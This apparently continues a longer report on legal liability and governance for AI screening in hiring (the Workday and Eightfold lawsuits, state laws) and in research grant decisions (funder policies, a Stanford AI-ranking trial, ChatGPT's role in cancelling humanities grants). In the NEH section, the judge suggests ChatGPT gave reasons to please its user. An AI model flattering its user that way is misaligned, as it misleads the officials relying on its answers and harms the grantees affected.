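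It is less clear when the vendor is also liable. The federal statutes mostly regulate employers, and a software vendor does not, in the ordinary sense, hire anyone for its customers. But the statutes define "employer" to include an employer's agents.

### Mobley v. Workday

In 2023, Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has a disability, sued Workday but not the employers that use its hiring platform. He alleges that he applied for more than 100 jobs with those employers and that Workday's software screened him out because of his race, age and disability.

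In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin, of the federal court in San Francisco, let the case proceed on the theory that Workday may be its customers' agent. On this theory, a company that outsources the sorting and rejection of applicants delegates work that its own staff traditionally did, and the law applies to the vendor doing that work. She dismissed the claims that Workday was an employment agency and that it discriminated intentionally. On the agency claim, she held that Mobley had alleged enough for a court to find that Workday was an agent if he proves his allegations. Mondaq's *AI Hiring Under Fire* overstates the ruling when it says she "held" that Workday was an agent.

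A good practical argument for the agent theory is that, without it, if a vendor's model excluded older applicants at 500 employers, applicants would have to sue each employer separately for the same fault, and no single employer may have enough data to notice it. But a vendor that only supplies a tool, which the employer sets up and can ignore, does much less than a recruitment firm that decides whom to put forward. A spreadsheet can also sort applicants, and nobody thinks its maker is every user's agent. The theory's reach therefore depends on how much Workday's software does and how much employers leave to it.

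On 16 May 2025 Judge Lin preliminarily certified the age claim as a collective action, in which people with similar claims can opt in to one case. It covers people who have applied through Workday's platform since 24 September 2020 and were at least 40 when they applied, according to the plaintiffs' lawyers (Winston Cooks LLC, *Federal Court Authorizes Notice in Lawsuit Challenging AI Hiring Software*, 2026). More than 15,000 people joined. The certification allowed the lawyers to notify possible members but did not decide whether Workday discriminated.

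In the latest ruling on the claims themselves, on 22 June 2026, the judge rejected most of Workday's arguments for dismissing an amended complaint. Black Enterprise's *Workday Loses Bid To Dismiss AI Hiring Bias Lawsuit* (2026) reports that claims under California's employment law and the federal disability law survived, while a claim about Asian American applicants failed on procedural grounds. One surviving allegation is that the software uses employment gaps as a proxy, which can disadvantage people who have been ill.

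The California claims matter for other vendors because many of the plaintiffs neither live in the state nor applied for jobs there. ITPro's *‘The claims in the suit are false’* quotes Workday's objection that California law makes no sense for a Texan applying to a Texas employer. The plaintiffs answer that Workday designed, trained and ran the software from its California headquarters, so the screening took place in the state. According to lawyers on Duane Morris' *The Class Action Weekly Wire*, the judge found this sufficient at the pleading stage. If the plaintiffs' argument holds up, a state with many software companies could in effect regulate screening for the whole country.

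Workday denies the allegations. It told ITPro that its tools "don't make hiring decisions", that customers keep full control, and that the software looks only at qualifications. The first two points are probably true of the contracts and settings, but customers may not have used that control. Some recruiters say they barely check what their software filters out.

On 10 November 2026 Workday asked the court to stop the plaintiffs from suing as a group. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) describes two filings. In one, Workday opposes nationwide classes for race, sex, age and disability claims, which it says would include millions of applicants to hundreds of employers. It calls itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge". In the other, Workday asks the court to break up the age collective, arguing that there is no evidence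 its AI scored the people who joined.

These arguments are stronger than the general denial. The case concerns three features, which two companies built and trained on different data, and each customer decides whether to switch them on. Workday's AI never scored people who applied to employers that left the features off. A group action requires a common practice, and 15,000 people whose applications went through different settings may not have been subject to one.

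But applicants can't know which settings an employer used, because only Workday and its customers have those records. If the court breaks up the collective, each member would have to sue alone, and few would pay a statistician to prove a difference in selection rates when suing over a single job they didn't get. The hearing on the age collective is due on 9 March 2027, according to Mills. ITPro wrote after the June ruling that a class action would go ahead, but in November the court had not yet decided whether to certify any class.

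### Kistler v. Eightfold

The plaintiffs in a second case do not need to prove discrimination. Erin Kistler and Sruti Bhaumik sued Eightfold, another recruitment platform, in a California state court on 20 January 2026. Kistler, who has nearly 20 years' experience in product management, applied for senior jobs at PayPal but did not get an interview. The Independent's *Job hunters sue AI hiring firm for ranking them without their knowledge* reports that Bhaumik received an automatic rejection from Microsoft two days after applying.

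Job applicants allege that Eightfold collected data about them from social media, location records and other sources, scored their "likelihood of success" from 0 to 5, and passed the scores to employers. They also allege that employers often discard low-scoring applicants before a person looks at their applications.

Their main claim relies on the Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970, which covers reports about people's character and background as well as their credit. The act regulates companies that assemble or evaluate information about people to supply such reports to employers. The employer must tell the applicant about the report and get her permission, and must give her a copy before rejecting her because of it. If she disputes an error, the reporting company must investigate it.

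If an AI score is a report of this kind, the pharmacy analyst could see what the software had recorded about her and dispute the record because it left out her SQL. She wouldn't have to show that the software treated women or older people worse. This would give her more than Colorado's law does, because she would get the report before the rejection became final.

Eightfold denies the allegations. According to Mondaq, it says its platform uses data that candidates intentionally share or that its customers provide. If this is right, the plaintiffs are wrong about secret data collection, but their case may still survive because a company can also "evaluate" information that somebody else supplied.

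National Law Review's *AI Hiring Tools and Consumer Reports* (2026) suggests two further defences. The statute exempts reports that contain only information about the report maker's own dealings with the applicant, and a vendor could argue that it does not assemble data "for the purpose of providing consumer reports to third parties". The second defence seems stronger, because software that an employer runs on its own applicants' CVs looks more like a tool than an outside report, though a vendor that adds data from a billion other profiles looks much more like a credit bureau.

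The complaint also cites guidance from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, according to National Law Review's *Scoring Applicants?* (2026). The bureau said in 2024 that the Act could cover algorithmic scores used in hiring, but it withdrew that guidance in May 2025, so the plaintiffs must now rely mostly on the statute itself.

The possible damages are large because they do not depend on anyone's loss. Federal law provides $100 to $1,000 for a wilful violation, and the plaintiffs also seek $10,000 per violation under a similar California law. For 100,000 applicants with one violation each, the federal sum alone would be $10–100 million. *California Courts of Appeal Split on Standing Requirement* (Fliegel and Simons, 2026) reports that California's appeal courts disagree about whether people who suffered no concrete injury can bring such claims in state court. The disagreement matters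 to applicants who cannot show that they lost a job because of their score.

### Who pays when both are at fault

Vendors' contracts often pass the risk to the employer, for example by requiring it to cover the vendor's legal costs. The Colorado General Assembly's Act limits this. When a tool covered by the Act leads to unlawful discrimination, courts divide fault between the vendor and the employer, and a contract cannot make one pay for the other's discrimination, though insurance is still allowed.

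Suppose an applicant wins $100,000, and the court assigns 30% of the fault to the vendor for a model that penalises career gaps and 70% to the hospital for ignoring a warning about it. The vendor cannot use its contract to make the hospital pay its $30,000 share. But the vendor is liable only if the hospital used the tool as the vendor had intended, marketed or agreed. If the hospital used software sold for scheduling interviews to reject people, only the hospital would be liable, provided the vendor had supplied the documentation the law requires.

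The Act states that using automated technology is no defence to liability for discrimination. Mills reports that Connecticut has had a rule of this kind since October 2026 and calls it the strictest in any state, but Colorado's is very similar. These rules may change less than they seem to, because American employers were already liable for the effects of the tests they used.

### The federal retreat from disparate impact

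In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to give enforcement of disparate-impact law the lowest possible priority. That September the EEOC, which handles workplace discrimination complaints, told its staff to close the remaining complaints based only on disparate impact. Continuing the same policy, it has also moved to withdraw the four-fifths guideline and end employers' annual reports on race and sex.

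An executive order cannot repeal a statute, though. Congress wrote the three steps of a disparate-impact case into Title VII in 1991, and courts still have to apply them. When the EEOC closes a complaint, it issues a notice that gives the applicant 90 days to sue. Intentional discrimination remains a federal priority, and it could include adjusting a model to favour one race.

The retreat matters most for screening software because its unfairness usually shows up only in selection rates. The EEOC could demand records from an employer before bringing a case and look for a pattern across thousands of applicants. A rejected applicant knows only about her own decision, and to get the same records she has to find a lawyer, file a complaint and survive a motion to dismiss. In Mobley's case, the parties were still arguing over who could sue together more than three years after he started. If the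 government also stops requiring employers to keep records on selection by race and sex, her lawyers may find less evidence.

Federal appeals courts in Chicago and Atlanta have held that the age discrimination law lets employees, but not job applicants, sue for disparate impact. Those rulings do not bind the court in San Francisco, but an applicant in Illinois or Florida would have to rely on state law or prove intentional discrimination.

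State law therefore matters more than it did. California and Illinois, and people who sue under their laws, can bring cases over discriminatory effects whatever the federal agencies do. In December 2025 Trump also tried to limit the states' role by ordering the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. Such a challenge is easier to bring against a law written specifically for AI, such as Colorado's, than against a general ban on discrimination that also covers software.

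## How research and charitable funders govern AI screening

Few of the rules on AI hiring apply to grant decisions. The EU's AI Act doesn't list research grants among its high-risk uses, and New York City's audit law covers only jobs and promotions. Funders mostly write their own rules, which deal far more with applicants' and reviewers' use of AI than with the funders' own software.

### How funding differs from hiring

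Funders are under less pressure than employers to accept rough screening just to fill a place. An employer is worse off every week a post stays empty, whereas a funder can often fund a few more or fewer projects, or keep some of its budget for the next round.

Research quality is also harder to settle. The hospital will eventually see whether its new analyst's reports are right, but experts may still disagree about a project ten years after it ended.

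Grant proposals may also describe unpublished ideas that a rival could use, whereas a CV mostly lists things that former employers and colleagues already know. A funder that sends proposals to an outside company's LLM discloses any such ideas to that company, possibly without the researchers' consent.

Finally, public funders spend taxpayers' money and can be required to justify how they spend it. A private foundation can support opera instead of sailing because its founder liked opera, and it usually doesn't have to explain that choice to sailing groups.

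### The general laws that still apply

Data protection law covers funders as well as employers. Article 22 of the GDPR could apply if software alone refused someone a fellowship, since a refusal can end a research career. The case for applying it is weaker when a university applies for a team grant, because the regulation protects people, not institutions.

Public law binds government funders. American courts can set aside an agency's decision if it is "arbitrary and capricious", and agencies must respect constitutional protections for free speech. British courts can review UKRI's decisions, and the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights obliges EU bodies, including the agency that runs the ERC's grants, to give reasons for their decisions.

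Discrimination law applies to some private funders. In 2024 an American appeals court ruled that a foundation had probably broken a law against racial discrimination in contracts by running a grant contest open only to Black women. A foundation whose software sorted applicants by race could face a similar claim.

### What five funders allow

Funders must decide whether applicants may use AI, whether reviewers may, and whether and how they will use it themselves. The table compares the rules of the NIH, the NSF, UKRI, the ERC and the DFG, Germany's main research funder. The years are when each funder announced its rule, but funders revise these rules often.

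| Funder | Applicants | Reviewers | The funder itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | Limited help only (2025) | No generative AI to analyse proposals or write critiques (2023) | Software routes proposals, finds overlaps and scans for certain words |
| NSF | Allowed, with disclosure encouraged (2023) | No uploading of proposals to unapproved tools (2023) | Staff expected to make full use of software tools (2025) |
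| UKRI | Allowed, with caution (2024) | No generative AI in assessment (2024) | Trials on past proposals |
| ERC | Allowed, but applicants remain fully responsible (2023) | Must keep proposals confidential and judge them personally | Panels of researchers do the scoring |
| DFG | Allowed if disclosed (2023) | Banned in 2023, guidance under consideration in 2026 | Reviewers and elected boards judge proposals |

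Of the five funders, the NIH is the strictest with applicants. thesify (2026), a company that sells writing software to researchers, notes that the NIH has moved its restriction on AI-written proposals from a one-off notice into its general grants policy. Using AI to check grammar or give feedback on text the researcher wrote is probably safe. If the NIH discovers after an award that AI wrote most of the proposal, it can refer the case for a research misconduct investigation and end the grant.

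These five are fairly typical. DORA found that most of the funders at its meetings let applicants use AI but make them certify that everything in the application is accurate. Most forbid reviewers to enter any part of a proposal into an AI system. Both rules depend largely on trust. Disclosure is also becoming hard to define, because AI features are now built into ordinary programs such as Microsoft Office, so researchers may use one without knowing it.

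The NIH's own use of AI began with administrative work. CITI Program, which trains researchers in compliance, describes one tool that helps staff send each proposal to the right review branch and another that matches proposals to programme officers. The NIH also uses AI to find overlapping proposals, and in the first quarter of 2024 it flagged and withdrew 243 of them. Withdrawal is more than an administrative matter for the applicant, although checking whether proposals overlap is a narrower task than judging their merit.

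Agencies with looser rules can move faster. ARPA-H, an American agency that funds ambitious health research, is piloting an LLM that helps to review proposals for one of its programmes. According to Granted AI's *ARPA-H Will Let LLMs Read Your IGoR Proposal*, the programme's manager decided to run the pilot with the director's authorisation, without needing an outside board's approval. Granted AI sells grant-writing software, so it gains from interest in such changes. This approach lets the agency learn quickly whether the software works, but it leaves the decision to very few people.

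### When only applicants may use AI

Many funders now let applicants write with AI while reviewers have to read without it. To see what this does to the workload, take an (invented) call in which an LLM cuts the time to write a proposal from 120 hours to 40, and the number of proposals rises by half:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Proposals | 600 | 900 |
| Hours spent writing | 72,000 | 36,000 |
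| Hours spent reviewing, at 12 per proposal | 7,200 | 10,800 |

Researchers as a group save 32,400 hours, but it is the applicants who save time. Reviewers, who are mostly unpaid or poorly paid for this work, do 50% more of it.

There is a decent reason to treat applicants and reviewers differently. A reviewer who pastes an application into a chatbot puts someone else's ideas at risk, while an applicant who does so risks her own. The company that runs the chatbot may store the text or train a later model on it. Funders at DORA's meetings also worried that many AI services operate under foreign law.

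A ban may cause the leaks it is meant to prevent. A reviewer short of time can paste proposals into a free chatbot at home, and the funder will probably never know. A funder could offer a safer option by running an open-weight LLM on its own computers, as in the test on British proposals, which ran in UKRI's secure environment. This solves most of the confidentiality problem but doesn't make the LLM's assessments more accurate.

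Letting both applicants and reviewers use AI creates a different problem. Geraint Rees, who analysed the growth in applications with James Wilsdon, told a webinar that agents trained on the same work would both write and review the proposals. The system would then measure "how well agents simulate what funders have previously rewarded", Times Higher Education reports. Nobody has shown this happening at a funder, but it is plausible given the evidence that LLMs prefer text by the same model and that proposals with more AI text look more like earlier awards.

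Rees and Wilsdon call bans on applicants using AI "impossible to enforce", and Rees says that attempts to detect AI text produce a huge number of false positives. Bans on reviewers using AI face the same difficulty, and detectors have even less text to analyze because reviewers' reports are shorter.

### Trials on past proposals

A funder can test its own use of AI on old proposals without affecting any applicant. Chemistry World reports that UKRI, which allocates more than £8 billion a year, is opening up the data behind as many as 2,000 proposals so that researchers can explore whether generative AI could reduce the burden of peer review. Outside researchers can then check what funders and vendors claim about their own systems. But applicants wrote these proposals for reviewers, and some may contain ideas that are still sensitive. A careful funder would remove those ideas or ask permission,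 and either step makes the sample less representative.

Much of the guidance for such trials comes from *Funding by Algorithm*, a handbook that Denis Newman-Griffis and four colleagues wrote for the Research on Research Institute. One of those colleagues, Mike Thelwall, also led the test of LLMs on British proposals. The handbook is free to reuse, and DORA used it in writing a practical guide for funders. Neither the handbook nor DORA's advice is legally binding. The handbook's examples, which include the Swiss tool for matching reviewers and the "la Caixa" Foundation's system, are useful partly because funders publish little about what they have tried.

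Stanford Impact Labs, a university programme that funds research on social problems, ran one of the few trials that a funder has described in public. It receives over 70 letters of interest a year. Generalist reviewers choose about 15, which then go to experts. Before testing AI on this first step, the organisation assessed the risks and adopted several safeguards:

1. It told applicants about the trial and let them opt out.
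2. It set rules for data security and privacy.
3. It kept people accountable for the decisions, with human review.
4. It wrote down in advance what it wanted to learn.

For each letter, separate AI agents wrote a literature review, an academic analysis and a practical analysis. Another agent then compared the letters in pairs, picking the stronger letter in each of more than 1,000 matches. If all 70 letters were in one pool, each was in about 29 matches.

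The organisation turned the results into a ranking with the Elo system, which chess uses to rate players. If letters A and B have ratings $R_A$ and $R_B$, the expected chance that A wins is

$$E_A = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}$$

After each match, points move from the loser to the winner, and more points move if the win was unexpected. If A has 1,200 points and B has 1,000, A has an expected 76% chance of winning. With a typical setting, A would gain about 8 points for a win and B would gain about 24. After enough matches, the ratings settle into an order. Repeating matches removes random noise but not a consistent preference, so if the judge always likes one research method, the letters that propose it will rise to the top.

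The organisation checked the rankings against four years of its own decisions, covering more than 200 applications. The AI was as good as the generalist reviewers at picking out the proposals that eventually won funding. It took two days and cost about $200, compared with about $3,000 for the normal process.

This comparison is biased both against the AI and in its favor. Because of selective labels, the AI got no credit for spotting good proposals that the generalists had missed. But an agent that searches the literature on a four-year-old proposal might find papers that the funded project later produced, unless somebody prevents it.

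In the 2025–26 round, the organisation ran its usual process first and showed the AI's reports to key decision-makers just before they settled the shortlist. The reports included points about marginal proposals that reviewers had missed, and later helped staff find better experts and prepare interview questions. The organisation also noticed that the AI's choices might affect some fields or methods more than others, and it could not tell whether this was bias or better judgement.

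The cost saving is mostly hypothetical so far. Stanford Impact Labs intends to keep human review of every proposal, so the $200 for AI screening adds to the $3,000 for human review unless reviewers spend less time on each proposal. The screening may still be good value as a second opinion on 70 proposals for less than $3 each.

The opt-out protects applicants with confidential ideas, but it has limits. Applicants may suspect that opting out will count against them, and if the funder comes to rely on the AI's reports, proposals without one will seem less well supported. Applicants need to know that a person will read their proposals in full, and the funder could check afterwards whether those who opted out did worse.

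### Assessing people instead of proposals

Rees and Wilsdon suggest that funders assess researchers more than proposals, using AI to build a profile of each applicant's publications, collaborators, range of methods and career path. The funder would then shortlist people whose record fits what they claim in the application. The Research on Research Institute adds that the software could look for signs of novelty and potential impact.

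The idea has considerable merit. Applicants need years to build a record of finished projects, but they can produce a polished proposal in an afternoon. AI can also read all 80 of a researcher's papers, which no panel member will do.

Rees and Wilsdon themselves raise the main objection, that such a system could concentrate money on people who have already been successful. This could happen even if the system made no factual mistakes. Suppose two equally good researchers apply for a fellowship, and one wins by luck. She hires an assistant and publishes six papers in three years, while the other publishes three. If their profiles are accurate, the winner will rank higher in the next round and will probably win again.

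Rees says that funders should judge a researcher's track record relative to their career stage. This helps a 30-year-old who would otherwise compete with a 60-year-old, but not the unlucky researcher in the example, because both researchers there are at the same stage. A funder could instead judge what people achieved relative to the money they had, though that would favour cheap research, and some good research is expensive.

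Checking whether an applicant's record fits her claims can mean verifying facts or judging whether her past work resembles what she proposes. Few people would object to software looking up three clinical trials that an applicant says she has run. But software that compares past work with the proposal might mark down a physicist who proposes a project in cell biology. People who change fields sometimes bring methods that nobody in the new field has tried, so this comparison would penalise some of the unconventional work that funders say they want.

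The profile would also have trouble judging people who have good reasons for a thin record, such as a researcher who spent five years in industry under a confidentiality agreement. Someone with an ordinary record at a little-known university may have had less time and equipment. Rees and Wilsdon want the system to be transparent so that such biases are easier to find. But once researchers know that it counts collaborators, some will add names to their papers, and AI can help write papers as well as proposals.

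The proposal is most convincing for large grants to established teams, where there is plenty to check and continuity matters, and least convincing for first grants. A funder that adopted it could set aside money for people who have never held a grant and judge them on short proposals and interviews. One reader of Times Higher Education also suggested interviews, and another replied that there are too many applicants for that. Both points are reasonable, so the funder would still have to choose whom to interview.

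### ChatGPT and the cancelled humanities grants

AI screening can also remove grants that people have already won. In April 2025 the American government cancelled more than 1,400 grants from the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH), a federal agency, worth over $100 million. Scholarly associations, writers and researchers sued. The evidence in McMahon's *Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), the ruling by a federal judge in New York, gives an unusually detailed view of how officials used the software:

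1. NEH staff rated grants made since January 2021 for their connection to diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI), environmental justice and "gender ideology", all of which President Trump had ordered agencies to stop funding.
2. Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh took over the review. They worked for the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a new unit under the president, and neither had any experience of grants or the humanities. Fox had already searched the grant descriptions for words such as "tribal", "equality" and "gay".
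3. For grants that the staff had rated as unrelated to these topics, Fox gave ChatGPT the short description and asked, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" He wanted a yes or no and an explanation in under 120 characters.
4. The two men merged ChatGPT's answers with the staff's ratings and used the result to pick grants to cancel.

Fox didn't define DEI for ChatGPT and didn't know how it understood the term. He and Cavanaugh read none of the applications. ChatGPT answered yes for an edition of ancient Roman laws, because it "contributes to understanding Roman history and law", and for a project to digitise recordings of the Boston Pops orchestra. The words "at all" in the prompt made such answers likely, since nearly any work on history or culture relates to diversity in some way. McMahon guesses that ChatGPT may have supplied reasons to please its user.

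**The NEH's acting chairman did not decide which grants to cancel.** Michael McDonald, who held the post, did not know that ChatGPT had written the explanations. He asked DOGE to spare grants whose explanations showed no link to DEI, and added that "it's your decision". Fox and Cavanaugh, who had taken authority over the grants but had not read the applications, rejected his request. The officials who understood the grants had no authority to decide. DOGE staff then wrote the cancellation letters and typed in McDonald's signature. About 40 grants from the Biden years survived.

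McMahon ruled on 7 May 2026 that the cancellations violated the First Amendment by punishing grantees for their viewpoints, and that they also violated the constitution's guarantee of equal protection. McMahon also ruled that DOGE had no legal authority to choose or end NEH grants.

The government argued that ChatGPT was the source of any viewpoint discrimination. McMahon replied that ChatGPT was "the Government's chosen instrument" and that officials had written the question and adopted the answers. The government could not name one case in which Fox had disagreed with ChatGPT's explanation and kept the grant. The ruling clearly states that an agency is responsible for what its software does, although one district court's ruling does not bind other courts.

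The government's better argument was that it does not have to fund every kind of speech, and McMahon accepts that Congress can limit what federal money supports. But Congress had told the NEH to support work that reflects the country's diversity, including the culture of minority communities, so DOGE was cancelling grants for a quality the law treats as a reason to award them.

She ruled the cancellations unlawful because officials set out to remove grants for the ideas they seemed to express. The cancellations would still have been unlawful if ChatGPT had labelled every grant correctly. She did not rule that using AI to review grants is illegal.

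### Scanning health grants for words

The NIH screens its grants for political priorities in a more formal way, with software that looks for particular terms. NIH's *Staff Guidance* (2025), issued on 12 December, sets out the steps:

1. Staff scan every project with the tool before making a new award or paying the next instalment of an old one. If it finds nothing, the money can go out.
2. If it flags a project, staff compare the project with the director's published priorities and record exactly what does not fit.
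3. They then negotiate changes with the university. These should normally alter part of the work and not just its wording, and they become binding terms of the grant.
4. If negotiation fails, the NIH refuses the award or ends the grant. The director has to approve every termination.

A second scan and a central review team check projects before the money goes out. On paper, the software only decides which files people read, and a named official makes the most serious decision. Staff must also consider what the researchers have done because they were relying on the grant, such as hiring people. This is far more careful than what happened at the NEH. One commentator quoted by Colleges4us (2025) called the guidance a positive step because researchers can push back.

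An unnamed NIH programme director describes a less orderly process in Government Executive's *‘Highly problematic for a thousand reasons’* (2026). The programme director says that nobody has given employees the list of terms, so they have pieced one together from projects that ran into trouble. If a report mentions "diverse perspectives", staff must justify the word or have the researcher write something like "various perspectives". The programme director did not know who has the final say on a flagged word, and an NIH spokesperson did not answer that question. This is one person's account, but it covers everyday cases that the NIH director never sees.

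Keeping the list secret mostly makes it harder to show that the tool flags harmless sentences. Secrecy might stop researchers from simply avoiding the terms, but staff are already avoiding them. Each flag also delays funding. NOTUS's *NIH Pauses New Funding for Grants That Include ‘Health Equity,’ ‘Structural Racism’* reports that the NIH's director had earlier indicated there would be no "banned words". The guidance lets a project with a flagged term continue only after staff have dealt with the problem, so for a laboratory that has to pay salaries, a flagged term may not be very different from a banned one.

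Another part of the NIH's parent department, the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), uses AI in a similar way. The Administration for Children and Families, which funds child welfare work, has screened grants and applications for DEI and "gender ideology" since March 2025 with tools from the software company Palantir, according to The Story Exchange's account of a WIRED investigation. Briefly's *HHS Is Using AI Tools From Palantir to Target 'DEI'* adds that a second company, Credal AI, helps with these audits, and that a programme office makes the final review after the software raises initial flags. As with recruiters, whether that review protects applicants depends on conditions such as whether staff read the application and can safely disagree with the flag.

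Courts have not yet given grantees a simple remedy. Waldman (2025), in *Federal Judge Deems Trump Administration’s Termination of NIH Grants Illegal*, reports that in June 2025 a judge called earlier NIH grant cancellations "void and illegal" and ordered the agency to restore some of the grants. That August, the Supreme Court put that order on hold because such disputes probably belong in a separate court that handles government contracts. The cancellations came before the December guidance, which tells staff to leave grants under litigation alone.

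McMahon kept the humanities case because the grantees based their claims on the Constitution rather than their contracts, and because she ordered no payments. The government has to withdraw its cancellation letters, but a writer who is still owed $10,000 may need to sue again to get it.

### What a refused applicant can learn and contest

The letters to the humanities grantees did not mention ChatGPT and gave only general reasons, such as that the grant no longer served the agency's "needs and priorities." When the grantees sued, the government first produced 27 documents as the full record of its decision, and none of them mentioned AI. The keyword searches and ChatGPT's answers were among some 3,700 further documents produced after the judge ordered the government to look again, and few refused applicants can pursue a lawsuit that far.

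The ordinary routes depend on the funder:

| Funder | What a refused applicant usually gets | What she can contest |
|---|---|---|
| NIH | Reviewers' critiques | Bias, conflicts of interest, missing expertise or factual errors in the peer review |
| NSF | Reviews | How the agency handled the proposal, by asking it to reconsider |
| UKRI and the ERC | Comments from reviewers or the panel | Mistakes in procedure |
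| Private foundation | Often a standard letter | Usually nothing |

Funders designed these appeal routes for human reviewers, and the routes work poorly when software is involved. If an LLM summarises a proposal for an NIH panel and leaves out the control group, the applicant could appeal on the ground of factual error, provided the mistake appears in the critiques. But if a scan for certain words flags her proposal after the panel has approved it, appealing the peer review would not help. Her only practical option is to negotiate with staff who may not know which words triggered the flag.

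U.S. federal policy offers further protection in principle by requiring agencies that use "high-impact" AI to test it beforehand, monitor it, and give people a timely human review and a chance to appeal where appropriate. Each agency decides whether its own software qualifies, based on whether the output is a principal basis for a significant decision. FedScoop's *Fewer than 1% of HHS's AI uses are 'high impact.'* reports that HHS put only two of its nearly 450 uses in this category. Neither involves grants. The department also plans to have generative AI do "the first cut at scoring" essays from applicants for health-service and nursing scholarships, which it did not class as high-impact either. If the first cut determines whose essays a person reads, that designation seems wrong, and rejected students lose a chance to appeal that the policy might have given them.

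In Europe, a rejected applicant can ask any funder, public or private, for the personal data it holds about her, which should include any score attached to her name. If software alone made the decision, she also has a right to an explanation of its logic. A funder whose staff review the flagged proposals, as the "la Caixa" Foundation's reviewers do, can reply that the software did not make the decision. She would then need to show that the review was a formality, which is difficult because the funder holds the evidence.

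Applicants to an American private foundation depend mostly on its goodwill. A foundation could tell them before they apply that it uses AI, as Stanford Impact Labs did, and could name the criterion on which a proposal failed. It could also let them report one factual error for a person to check.
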